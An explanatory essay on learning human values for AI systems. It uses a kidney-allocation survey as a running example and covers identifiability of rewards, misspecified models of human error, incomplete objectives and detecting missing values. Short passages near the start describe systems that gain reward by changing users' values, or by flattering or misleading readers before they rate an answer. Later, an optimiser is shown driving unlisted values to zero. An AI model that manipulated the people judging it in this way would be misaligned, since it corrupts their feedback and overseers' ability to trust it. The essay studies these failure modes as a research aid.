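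A team might try to remove the incentive to influence people by choosing more carefully whose judgments the system serves. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options and found a weakness in each:

| Judgments the system serves | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more freedom to change people |
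| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop any further, and may still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's about the next step only | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
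| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Inaction is often the only option that qualifies |

They consider the usual way of training chatbots similar to the second option, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads readers can earn a high score by changing their views before they judge it.

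The examples are deliberately simple and show that each failure is possible, not that it is common. They also assume that everyone's values, and how those values would change, are fully known, so uncertainty can't be causing these problems.

Stable answers are weaker evidence that a team has enough data when the AI system can change what its users value. If the system changes a user's values, the user's answers may become perfectly consistent, and a value model trained on them will converge. Collecting new data later may not help, because the user will sincerely ask for more of the same. The team can detect this kind of change by repeating questions only if some of the answers come from before the user started using the system or from people who never used it.

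### What people would think after reflection

Philosophers have proposed more demanding targets than the answer someone gives today. Nelson Goodman described one in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he argued that people justify the rules of logical inference by adjusting rules and particular inferences to each other. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change.

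John Rawls applied this method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together. The method starts from considered judgments, which people make in good conditions for thinking about justice. Rawls set aside judgments made with hesitation, in fear or distress, or by people who stand to gain.

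That filter removes too much for a kidney survey. It would discard hesitant judgments, which include the close calls that show how people trade years of life against dependents. It would also discard the views of patients on the waiting list because they stand to gain from the outcome, though a hospital has good reason to want those views. The adjustment process is more useful. A team could pick two of a judge's verdicts that no single rule can explain and ask the judge which one they would keep.

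Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target specifically for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In his simplest example, a person who wants a diamond asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, that person wants box B. The extrapolation goes much further than correcting such factual mistakes. The system would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Carroll and colleagues classify this as choosing one set of judgments as correct, so it has the weakness given in the table.

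One objection to both proposals is that people may reach different views through reflection depending on where they start. Suppose two judges both believe that past behaviour shouldn't affect medical care, and both would give a kidney to a non-drinker instead of a heavy drinker. These views conflict, so one judge gives up the verdict and the other gives up the principle. Both now have consistent views, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Either judge might even have chosen differently if another case had come up first.

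Rawls left open whether everyone's reflection would lead to the same principles. He also described a more ambitious version in which people consider every relevant moral theory and the arguments for it, but he doubted that anyone could complete it. More arguments might lead the two judges to agree, but that isn't guaranteed. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the system refrains from acting when people disagree. That makes sense for decisions about humanity's future, but a hospital with one kidney has to give it to someone, even if it chooses by lottery.

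Another objection is that people may have no settled preference for reflection to uncover. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of psychological research suggesting that people often construct preferences while answering. They may choose one option over another but give the rejected one a higher rating, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In the harmfulness data, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. If people form their answers partly in response to the question, further questions and arguments may produce new answers, and someone has to choose which sequence of questions counts as proper reflection.

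Constructed preferences can still contain useful information. If a person chooses patient A in 75% of contexts, a model can learn that they lean towards A, as long as the variation comes from considerations the person accepts as relevant. It should not learn variation caused by the order of the options or by a rewording that keeps the same meaning. A person may also waver between two closely matched patients but always count dependents in a patient's favour, in which case the direction of that effect can be stable even if its exact weight isn't.

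A team can test for this more modest kind of stability. It can repeat some questions after several days, reword them, reverse the order of the options, and show people their own conflicting answers along with the best arguments on each side. It can also randomize the order of the arguments to check whether people's conclusions depend on which one they heard first. If a judge remains divided after all this, the model should predict that division instead of assigning the judge a firm preference.

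## Can different values explain the same data?

Even if judges never changed their minds and a team could ask them unlimited questions, several value models might still fit all the answers. A value model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. If it isn't, the team can't determine which model is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, note in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the same behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an extreme case. If the reward is zero for everything, no action is better than any other, so whatever a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule gives a single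 answer, but the answer comes partly from the rule itself and not from evidence about the person.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function would leave unlimited data of a given kind exactly the same. These are some of the ambiguities they found:

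| Data | What unlimited data leave open | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | How much worse the rejected actions are | The best action is no longer available |
| Demonstrations by someone whose errors follow the exponential model | How the reward is split between the possible outcomes of an action | Those outcomes become more or less likely |
| Comparisons without errors | In some tasks, how much better one outcome is than another | The system has to weigh risks |
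| Comparisons whose errors follow the exponential model | The reward for events that can't happen where people made the comparisons | The system works somewhere they can happen |

The last row assumes that people can compare any two pieces of behaviour, however short.

Comparisons with errors narrow down a judge's values more than comparisons without them. Suppose one judge weighs years of life at 0.2 and dependents at 0.5, and another weighs them at 0.4 and 1.0. If neither ever made a mistake, they would make the same choice in every case. If their errors follow the exponential model, the first judge picks patient A over patient B 73% of the time and the second does so 88% of the time, so the error rate shows how strong each judge's preferences are. But as Skalse and colleagues stress, this works only if the errors have exactly the assumed form. Otherwise, a careless judge with strong preferences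 can be indistinguishable from a careful judge with weak ones.

A similar difficulty arises when people are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an AI system assumes only that a person's choices eventually become nearly optimal, it can generally infer only their preferred action in each situation. To learn how they rank the other actions, it needs stronger assumptions about their mistakes.

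Some ambiguities are harmless. Adding ten to every score doesn't change any choice, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that fixing the reward of one reference action is enough to make the reward function unique. Similarly, suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. Its designers could instead give it 4 points for picking the parcel up, take them back if it puts the parcel down before delivering it, and give it 6 more on delivery. Without discounting, the same actions are best under both schemes.

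Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are good enough if a system only needs to find the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception. Knowing that a judge prefers 20 extra years of life to 8, and 8 to none, doesn't show whether they would prefer a certain 8 years to an even chance of 20 or none.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose an operation succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 0 for success and 10 for failure. The operation's average reward is 5 under both, so they fit a surgeon's decisions about when to operate equally well. At a hospital where the operation succeeds 90% of the time, its average reward is 9 under the first and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the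 learned rewards can be completely wrong wherever the probabilities have changed. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. If people directly compared a success with a failure, their answers would remove this ambiguity.

### A goal pursued well, or its opposite pursued badly

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

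Suppose a judge always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life. The judge may value years of life and choose well, or may want patients to die sooner and always pick the wrong patient for that goal. Either way, the judge would make the same choice in every possible case.

If the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the difference in scores by β, the judge's reliability, the two explanations differ only in the signs of the weights and β. Weights of 0.2 and 0.5 with β = 1 give a probability of 0.73 for patients A and B, and so do weights of −0.2 and −0.5 with β = −1. Developers rule out the second solution by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible, but collecting more choices cannot confirm that assumption.

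Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They assume the learner already has a description of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

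When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help when inferring a person's values from their behaviour. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations need programs barely longer than that. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and so never makes a mistake.

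A realistic explanation must include many details about human biases. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much they will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd explanations. It also can't separate the realistic explanation from its opposite, in which the person's goals and competence are both reversed, because the opposite takes only two extra minus signs.

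An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language used to express it, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, the absurd explanations are among the simplest and the opposite explanation is about as simple as the realistic one. They argue, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on this unproved claim.

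Real learning systems are unlikely to end up with reversed values, because their designers assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption comes from the designers, not the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational, and conclude that people must share such assumptions.

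### Becoming confident in a wrong answer

Assuming that people choose better than chance rules out reversed values but not smaller errors. Suppose judges value a year of life at 0.1 and a dependent at 1.0, so patient A scores 1.5 and patient B scores 2.5. The survey always lists A first, and judges unknowingly add 1.0 to the score of whichever patient comes first. A and B then seem equally deserving, so half the judges choose A.

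The learner is given that a dependent counts for 1.0 and estimates how much a year counts for. It assumes that judges make only random errors. Under that assumption, the even split means that A's ten extra years are worth as much as B's two dependents, so the learner puts the value of a year at 0.2, twice the true value.

The learner must then choose between a patient who would gain 15 more years and one who has two more dependents. By the judges' own values, the dependents matter more, by 2.0 to 1.5. If the learner starts with no view about the value of a year and exactly half the judges choose A, its posterior develops like this:

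| Judgments | 95% range for the value of a year | Probability that the patient with more years should get the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.24 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.196 to 0.204 | almost 100% |

The range still includes the true value of 0.1 after 10 judgments, but not after 100. More data then only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong choice, and a Bayesian stopping rule would let it stop collecting data. Held-out judgments from the same survey wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model predicts that half the judges will choose A, and half do. Listing B first would reveal the problem, since only 12% would then choose A.

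Listing order is an easy case because everyone agrees that it shouldn't matter. Other errors are harder to distinguish from values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead, and so heads for a small reward nearby instead of a larger one further away. A learner that assumes only random errors concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. In these simulations, the irrationality itself sometimes made rewards easier to infer, but assuming the wrong kind of irrationality made the inferences much less accurate.

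A learner can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people's choices often depend on rewards they expect later. Standard methods can fail to separate those expectations from what people value for its own sake. For example, a driver who stops for petrol wants to get somewhere, but a learner might conclude that the driver enjoys filling up. The paper shows that a system trained on rewards learned this way can be severely misaligned.

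### How accurate must the model of people be?

One response is to build what psychologists know about human error into models of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several attempts. Some researchers modelled people who give too much weight to the near future, and others modelled people who avoid or seek risk. Another group tried to learn people's biases from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will be free of error, so they think it matters how much damage a small error does.

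Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of them can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But to construct such a case, the researchers had to place the person's biases at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that:

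expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of people

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model of people by KL divergence, and c describes how sharply the choices distinguish between different weights. The condition roughly requires that raising the reward for an option never makes people less likely to choose it. They found counterexamples, but many of the biases they simulated satisfied the condition. In experiments with simulated and real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

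A limit on the error is reassuring only if errors within it are too small to change the decision. In the listing-order example, the error in the model of people is about 0.12. If a year is worth between 0.1 and 0.2, c is about 20, so the formula allows an error of up to 0.11 in the value of a year. The actual error is 0.10, which is within the theorem's limit but still large enough to send the kidney to the wrong patient.

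Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object to measuring the error by the distance between weights, because weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but imply opposite choices. They instead use a measure based on how reward functions rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the model of human behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

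The two groups disagree partly because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function a person might have, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens under conditions they consider typical. A team can't tell from its choice data alone whether its case is typical. It can at least avoid assuming that people behave perfectly optimally. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that inference based on that assumption tolerates no error in it, whereas the exponential model tolerates many kinds of error.

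### Adding other kinds of evidence

A team can also observe people in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations can determine the reward function if they come from sufficiently different environments, or from people with the same rewards who discount the future at two different rates. In the operation example, the two reward functions predict the same choice when the operation succeeds half the time but different choices when it succeeds 90% of the time, so watching surgeons at both hospitals would distinguish them.

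This method requires a known model of how people choose. It also can't distinguish an ordinary judge from one who wants the opposite outcome and always fails to get it, because both act the same way in every environment.

Combining different kinds of data can help too. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. However, they found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so adding a new environment may help more than adding a new kind of data.

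People can also explain their choices. In the listing-order example, the learner concludes that one dependent is worth five years of life. If the team asked the judges directly, they might say ten, which matches their true values. The mismatch would show that something is wrong with the survey, the explanations or the model of how people choose. But the judges are unlikely to say that they chose A because it came first, so their explanations probably wouldn't reveal the cause.

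To interpret explanations, a learner also has to assume something about how well people know and report their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's accounts of their own rationality can show which assumption is right. They cite studies in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments. Explanations are still useful because they tend to be wrong in different ways from choices, but when the two disagree, the team has to decide which to trust.

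### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a van collects points on its way to a destination. Participants first learned how the game awards points, then saw pairs of short routes and said which they preferred.

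The researchers wanted people to follow one of two rules. The score rule favours the route that has earned more points so far. The regret rule favours the route whose moves were closer to the best possible play. The rules conflict when one van has picked up a coin but driven away from its destination. Most research on learning from comparisons assumes people follow the score rule, but earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the regret rule describes people's choices better.

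Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared three ways of influencing people. They displayed the relevant figures next to each route, trained people to calculate and apply a rule, or changed only the wording of the question. For the score rule, for example, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". They also tested whether training carried over to a new game. The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule, without and with the intervention:

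| | Score rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Each group had about 40 people for the first row, but only nine or ten for the others. In practice, the team can't display the figures, because that requires knowing the values it is trying to learn.

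Better agreement with a rule usually led to better learned rewards, but after training on the score rule, the learned reward functions often produced poor behaviour even though the answers fitted the model well. The researchers suspected that the data lacked comparisons between a route that had already reached the destination and one that hadn't. Without such comparisons, the data may not show whether the same amount has been added to the reward for every step. The results improved when the researchers added 50 such artificial comparisons. Making people's answers fit the assumed model therefore doesn't ensure that the answers identify their values.

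Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't fully test this claim. The values were the game's points, which the researchers had taught to every participant, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against a known standard. No such standard exists for judgments about kidney patients. If a team trained judges to follow a rule and their answers then fitted the rule better, the judges might be expressing their values more clearly or they might be following instructions.

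The participants' own views suggest that both can happen. They rated their agreement with the rule they had been taught from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and the average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the score rule. Training on the regret rule seems to have helped people apply a standard they already accepted. Training on the score rule produced many answers that fitted the model but that participants may not have endorsed. A team that trains its judges should ask them whether they agree with the rule, and compare their answers with those of untrained judges.

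Different rules can also be used together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting a separate dataset under each rule. In their lottery example, a winning ticket is better than a losing one under the score rule, but buying a ticket was a mistake under the regret rule, even if it won. If the learner is given the rule people used for each answer, it can learn both facts.

### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

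A team that says it has enough data is assuming something about how people's values lead to their answers. If more answers of the same kind fit that assumption poorly, they can sometimes show that it is wrong. But they can't confirm it, even if they fit well, because the team uses the assumption to interpret every answer.

Other evidence can test parts of the assumption that judges make only random errors. Reversing the order in which judges see the patients tests whether order affects their choices, and asking judges for their reasons tests whether those reasons match the model's description of their choices. But each test relies on further assumptions, such as that judges understand their own reasons. The team should report these assumptions alongside its results. For example, "a year of life counts for 0.2, give or take 0.004" is misleading without the words "if judges make only random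 errors".

Some of these assumptions are partly value judgments. Suppose judges give no weight to years of life beyond the fifteenth. They may believe that those years shouldn't count, or they may find it hard to imagine a patient's life that far ahead. Their choices would be the same either way. A hospital that counts the later years would override the judges' values in the first case but avoid their mistake in the second. The team can show judges what the later years might contain and ask again, but it still has to decide whether the new answers correct a mistake or reflect a change in values.

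## How could anyone tell that a value is missing?

Even a model that correctly describes how people turn their values into choices can weigh only the features it includes. If a value has no feature, the model has no weight for it, so the model's uncertainty won't show that the value is missing. A team has to look for signs of a missing value in answers the model can't explain and in the reasons people give when asked.

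### What an omission can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A designer writes an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and a machine then changes the world to score higher on that objective for as long as it can.

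Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because those are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no amount can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four stand at 5. But going further still improves the system's objective, so it stops only when revenue and engagement have reached 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell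 found the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes that the designers could have chosen.

As long as an unlisted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can score higher by moving resources from it to a listed attribute. If this process settles, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum.

How bad that is depends on how low the minimum is and what people get in exchange. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that overall value will fall below any given level if an unlisted attribute can fall far enough and changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Suppose that revenue and well-being can add up to at most 10. If people value a unit of each equally, a system that drives well-being down to −1,000 raises revenue to 1,010, and the total value is still 10. If revenue is worth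 only its square root, the total value after the same trade is about −968.

The theorem also requires an objective that never changes and a machine that pursues it without limit. Real systems seldom meet these conditions fully, so the result shows what an omission can do under strong optimization, not what it usually does. One remedy in the paper is to have the machine hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But someone would then have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has written down.

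The model also helps explain why people leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained by devoting slightly more of the limited resources to it. At the start of the example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, because well-being is already plentiful. Designers who listed what they most wanted to increase would rank revenue above well-being by about seven to one. Once the system had run well-being down to 1 and revenue up to 7, the ranking would reverse. A list of what people want more of therefore tends to omit what they already have, and an optimiser can take those things away.

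Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a broader claim informally in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He thinks that losing any one of several values would leave the future worthless. Such values would multiply rather than add. The recommender's final state scores 14.1 if its four attributes are added, but zero if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky supports his claim with thought experiments and says the full defence is spread over many other essays, so it is much less secure than the theorem.

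A commenter on the online post *On the fragility of values* objected that something can be plentiful even if nobody is maximising it. The modern economy, for example, produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to. The commenter also pointed out that many values are only means to other ends, and that leaving out a means does no damage if the end is on the list.

Leaving out a value is not always fatal. A system that maximises years of life gained will tend to favour younger patients, so a hospital that also cares about youth loses little by leaving it out. Omission does more harm when the missing value competes with the listed ones. If long waits leave patients in poorer health, a system that maximises years gained will keep passing over the people who have waited longest. Carbon dioxide also illustrates this danger, since a stable climate was missing from the objective too.

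### How complete is a model?

Economists have a way to measure how much of the predictable pattern in a dataset a model captures. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's error with the error of a naive guess and with the lowest error that any model could achieve using the same features:

completeness ratio = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

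Suppose that guessing which kidney patient a judge will choose is wrong 50% of the time, the team's model is wrong 20% of the time, and the best possible model would be wrong 15% of the time. The team's model then achieves (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.15), or about 86%, of the improvement over guessing that is possible with the recorded features.

Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table to estimate the best achievable error. For each distinct case, the table predicts people's average or most common answer to that case in the training data. The table requires no assumptions about how features combine, so with enough answers per case, no other rule based on the same features can do much better. They used it to predict how people price a gamble, choose a move in an unfamiliar game, and make up a sequence of coin tosses that looks random.

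| Task | Model | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing gambles | Expected utility | 11% |
| Pricing gambles | Prospect theory | 95% |
| Games in which no option is always worse than another | Players differ in how many steps ahead they reason | 68% |
| Games in which one option is much the best against random play | The same model | 97% |
| Imitating coin tosses | The better of two existing models | 24% |

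A low ratio suggests looking for new patterns in the features already recorded. A ratio near 100% means only new features can greatly improve the predictions. Prospect theory scored 95%, but its predictions were still far from perfect because people priced the same gamble differently and the data contained no feature that distinguished them. For a team checking whether its list of values is complete, a high ratio is therefore a reason to look for values outside the list.

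Suppose that the judges in the kidney survey could see how long each patient had waited, but the team hadn't recorded it. In the lookup table, the resulting variation in their answers appears as noise. When the team adds waiting times to the data, the best achievable error falls from 15% to 5%. The old model is still wrong 20% of the time, but its ratio is now (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 0.67. The earlier score of 0.86 was correct for the features the team had recorded, but it gave no information about any others.

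If the judges had never seen the waiting times, their answers couldn't have depended on them, so recording the times afterwards would leave the best achievable error at 15% and the ratio at 0.86. This would be worse in a way, because the value would be missing from the data as well as the model.

The team can get a partial warning by comparing the lookup table's accuracy with the noise ceiling. Suppose people repeat their answers to identical questions reliably enough that a model could be right 95% of the time, but the table is right only 85% of the time. The ten-point gap must come either from lasting disagreements among the judges or from their responses to details that the team didn't record.

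The ratio also depends on which cases the researchers chose, as the two scores for the same model of games show. A lookup table needs many answers to each distinct case. With eight attributes per patient and three possible values for each, there are 21.5 million different pairs of patients, so a team could test only a small selection of them. A table wouldn't work for chatbot answers, because nearly all of them are unique. A team could instead use the best available machine-learning model as the benchmark, but that model may also miss something, which would make the ratio too high.

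### Answers that no setting of the model explains

A team can sometimes detect a missing feature from judges' answers. Suppose a model of kidney judgments includes only years gained and dependents, but judges also add 0.4 to a patient's score for each year of waiting. The team shows them two patients who match on both features, one of whom has waited five years longer. The model predicts an even split whatever weights it uses, but 88% of judges choose the patient who has waited longer. By Lee's formula, about 18 judgments would usually be enough to detect a preference that strong.

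Matched pairs like this are an easy test to run, and they work best with real case files. A team that writes its own cases can vary only the things it has thought of. Two real patients who match on every recorded feature will still differ in dozens of other ways, and if people consistently favor one of them, at least one of those differences matters.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a similar check into the learner. Their robot estimates β, the person's reliability, together with the weights, whereas most learners assume a fixed value for β. If some set of weights explains what the person did, the robot infers a high β for those weights. If the person's behaviour looks inefficient under every set of weights, β is low for all of them, and the robot can conclude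 that it lacks the relevant feature.

In a test of this, 12 people moved a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. The robot had features for the distance to the table and to a laptop, among others, but none for the distance to a person. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights.

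The check failed when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person now avoided the laptop as well, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed fairly low when all 12 demonstrations were combined. The check can overlook a missing value when any listed feature happens to correlate with it, so it needs demonstrations from varied situations.

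There were also false alarms. The robot did have a feature for staying close to the table, and it calculated that the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, which looked more natural to them, so the robot's features seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly even though no feature was missing. From twelve demonstrations together, the robot learned the right weights.

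In another study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm by pushing it as it moved. When the robot lacked the feature they cared about, such as the angle of the cup, an ordinary learner adjusted the weights on its other features and learned unwanted behavior. The learner that estimated β mostly ignored these corrections and had significantly lower regret. When the robot had the right feature, the two learners did about equally well. Ignoring a correction is safer than misreading it, but it doesn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

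Low confidence can also mean that the person was careless. Repeating the questions helps distinguish carelessness from a missing value, because a person who cares about waiting time will give the same puzzling answer again.

Bobu and colleagues expect the check to get harder as models become more flexible. A model with three weights can fit only a limited range of answers, but one with billions of parameters can fit almost any set, so a missing value is more likely to be mistaken for noise or an odd combination of other features. It would take many more answers to show that no single setting of the parameters fits them all.

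*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses features that are on the list but that people neglected while teaching. It builds on the observation that when people pay attention to a feature, it varies little between their demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, either the person doesn't care about it or they had too much else to think about. The robot names the feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation slightly improved the learned reward on average, while those given without one made it slightly worse. The explanations always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well the robot finds it.

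In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons aimed at the neglected features. In simulation, their method beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

Both methods assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features, so neither can find a value missing from it. Some of their steps might even make such a value harder to find. A language model first removes or plays down features that seem irrelevant to the task, and in the earlier paper its instructions were to keep those a typical person would consider necessary, so an unusual concern could easily be dropped. The robot then tells people which features to concentrate on, which makes their answers more useful for those features but gives them less reason to react to anything else.

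### Asking people what the list leaves out

The direct way to find a missing value is to ask judges to explain each judgment in their own words, then check whether the model has a feature for each reason. If the judges had seen how long each patient had waited, this would reveal at once that the model lacked waiting time. For information they hadn't seen, it is better to ask what else they would want to know about the two patients before deciding.

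The reasons people give need checking, because people leave out influences they don't notice, such as the order of the options, and may name attributes that hardly affected their choices, as Keswani and colleagues' participants seem to have done. The team can treat each reason as a candidate value and test it with matched pairs. A candidate that fails the test may still be a value. Someone who says that waiting time should count, but ignores it when judging 60 pairs in a row, may have been in a hurry.

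Finding a value doesn't guarantee that it will get into the model. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study named dependents, for example, but the researchers left that factor out.

One rule in qualitative research is to keep interviewing until new interviews bring up no new themes, a point called saturation. *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) re-examined 60 interviews with women in two West African countries and found that saturation had occurred within the first 12. The basic elements of the broadest themes were present after six. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) distinguished hearing about an issue from understanding it. The full range of issues had come up after nine of its 25 interviews, but understanding what people meant by them took 16 to 24.

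These numbers are encouragingly small, but they come from focused studies of fairly similar people, and they mainly describe common themes. If everyone who holds a value mentions it, the chance of missing it depends on how many people hold it:

| Share of people who hold the value | Chance that 12 interviews all miss it | Interviews needed for a 95% chance of hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 11 |
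| 10% | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 299 |

Saturation is also a no-change rule and has the same weakness. Suppose a team stops after three interviews in a row without a new theme, but has yet to hear of ten values, each held by 2% of people independently of the others. The chance that the next three people mention none of the ten, and the team stops with all of them still missing, is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. To bring that chance below 5%, the team would have to wait for 15 such interviews in a row.

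### Estimating what nobody has mentioned yet

Alan Turing devised a more informative calculation during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate uses the things that have turned up exactly once to predict how often something entirely new will turn up:

share of future statements that name an unseen value ≈ number of values seen exactly once / number of statements

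Researchers usually apply this method to words and animal species, so the following figures for values are only an illustration. Suppose a team collects 500 statements of what matters in choosing a kidney patient, sorts them by the value they name, and finds that five values appear exactly once. The estimate is 5/500, so about 1% of further statements will name a value that isn't on the list.

This works because any one of the 500 statements can be treated as if it had arrived last. It would then have named a new value only if no other statement named the same one, which is true of five of the 500. The other 499 are almost as good a sample as all 500, so the next statement to arrive should have about the same chance of naming a new value.

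The result is rough when the counts are small. If four other values appear exactly twice, the typical error is about √(5 + 2 × 4)/500, or 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 1% estimate. The 1% is also a share of statements, so it could stand for one missing value that comes up once in 100 statements or for 100 missing values that each come up once in 10,000. Ecologists use a related formula to estimate the smallest number of unseen species that fits the counts. They square the number of species seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 25/8, or at least about three missing values.

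People also repeat themselves. If one judge mentions an unusual value in four statements, that value no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting how many people mention each value is safer than counting how many statements do.

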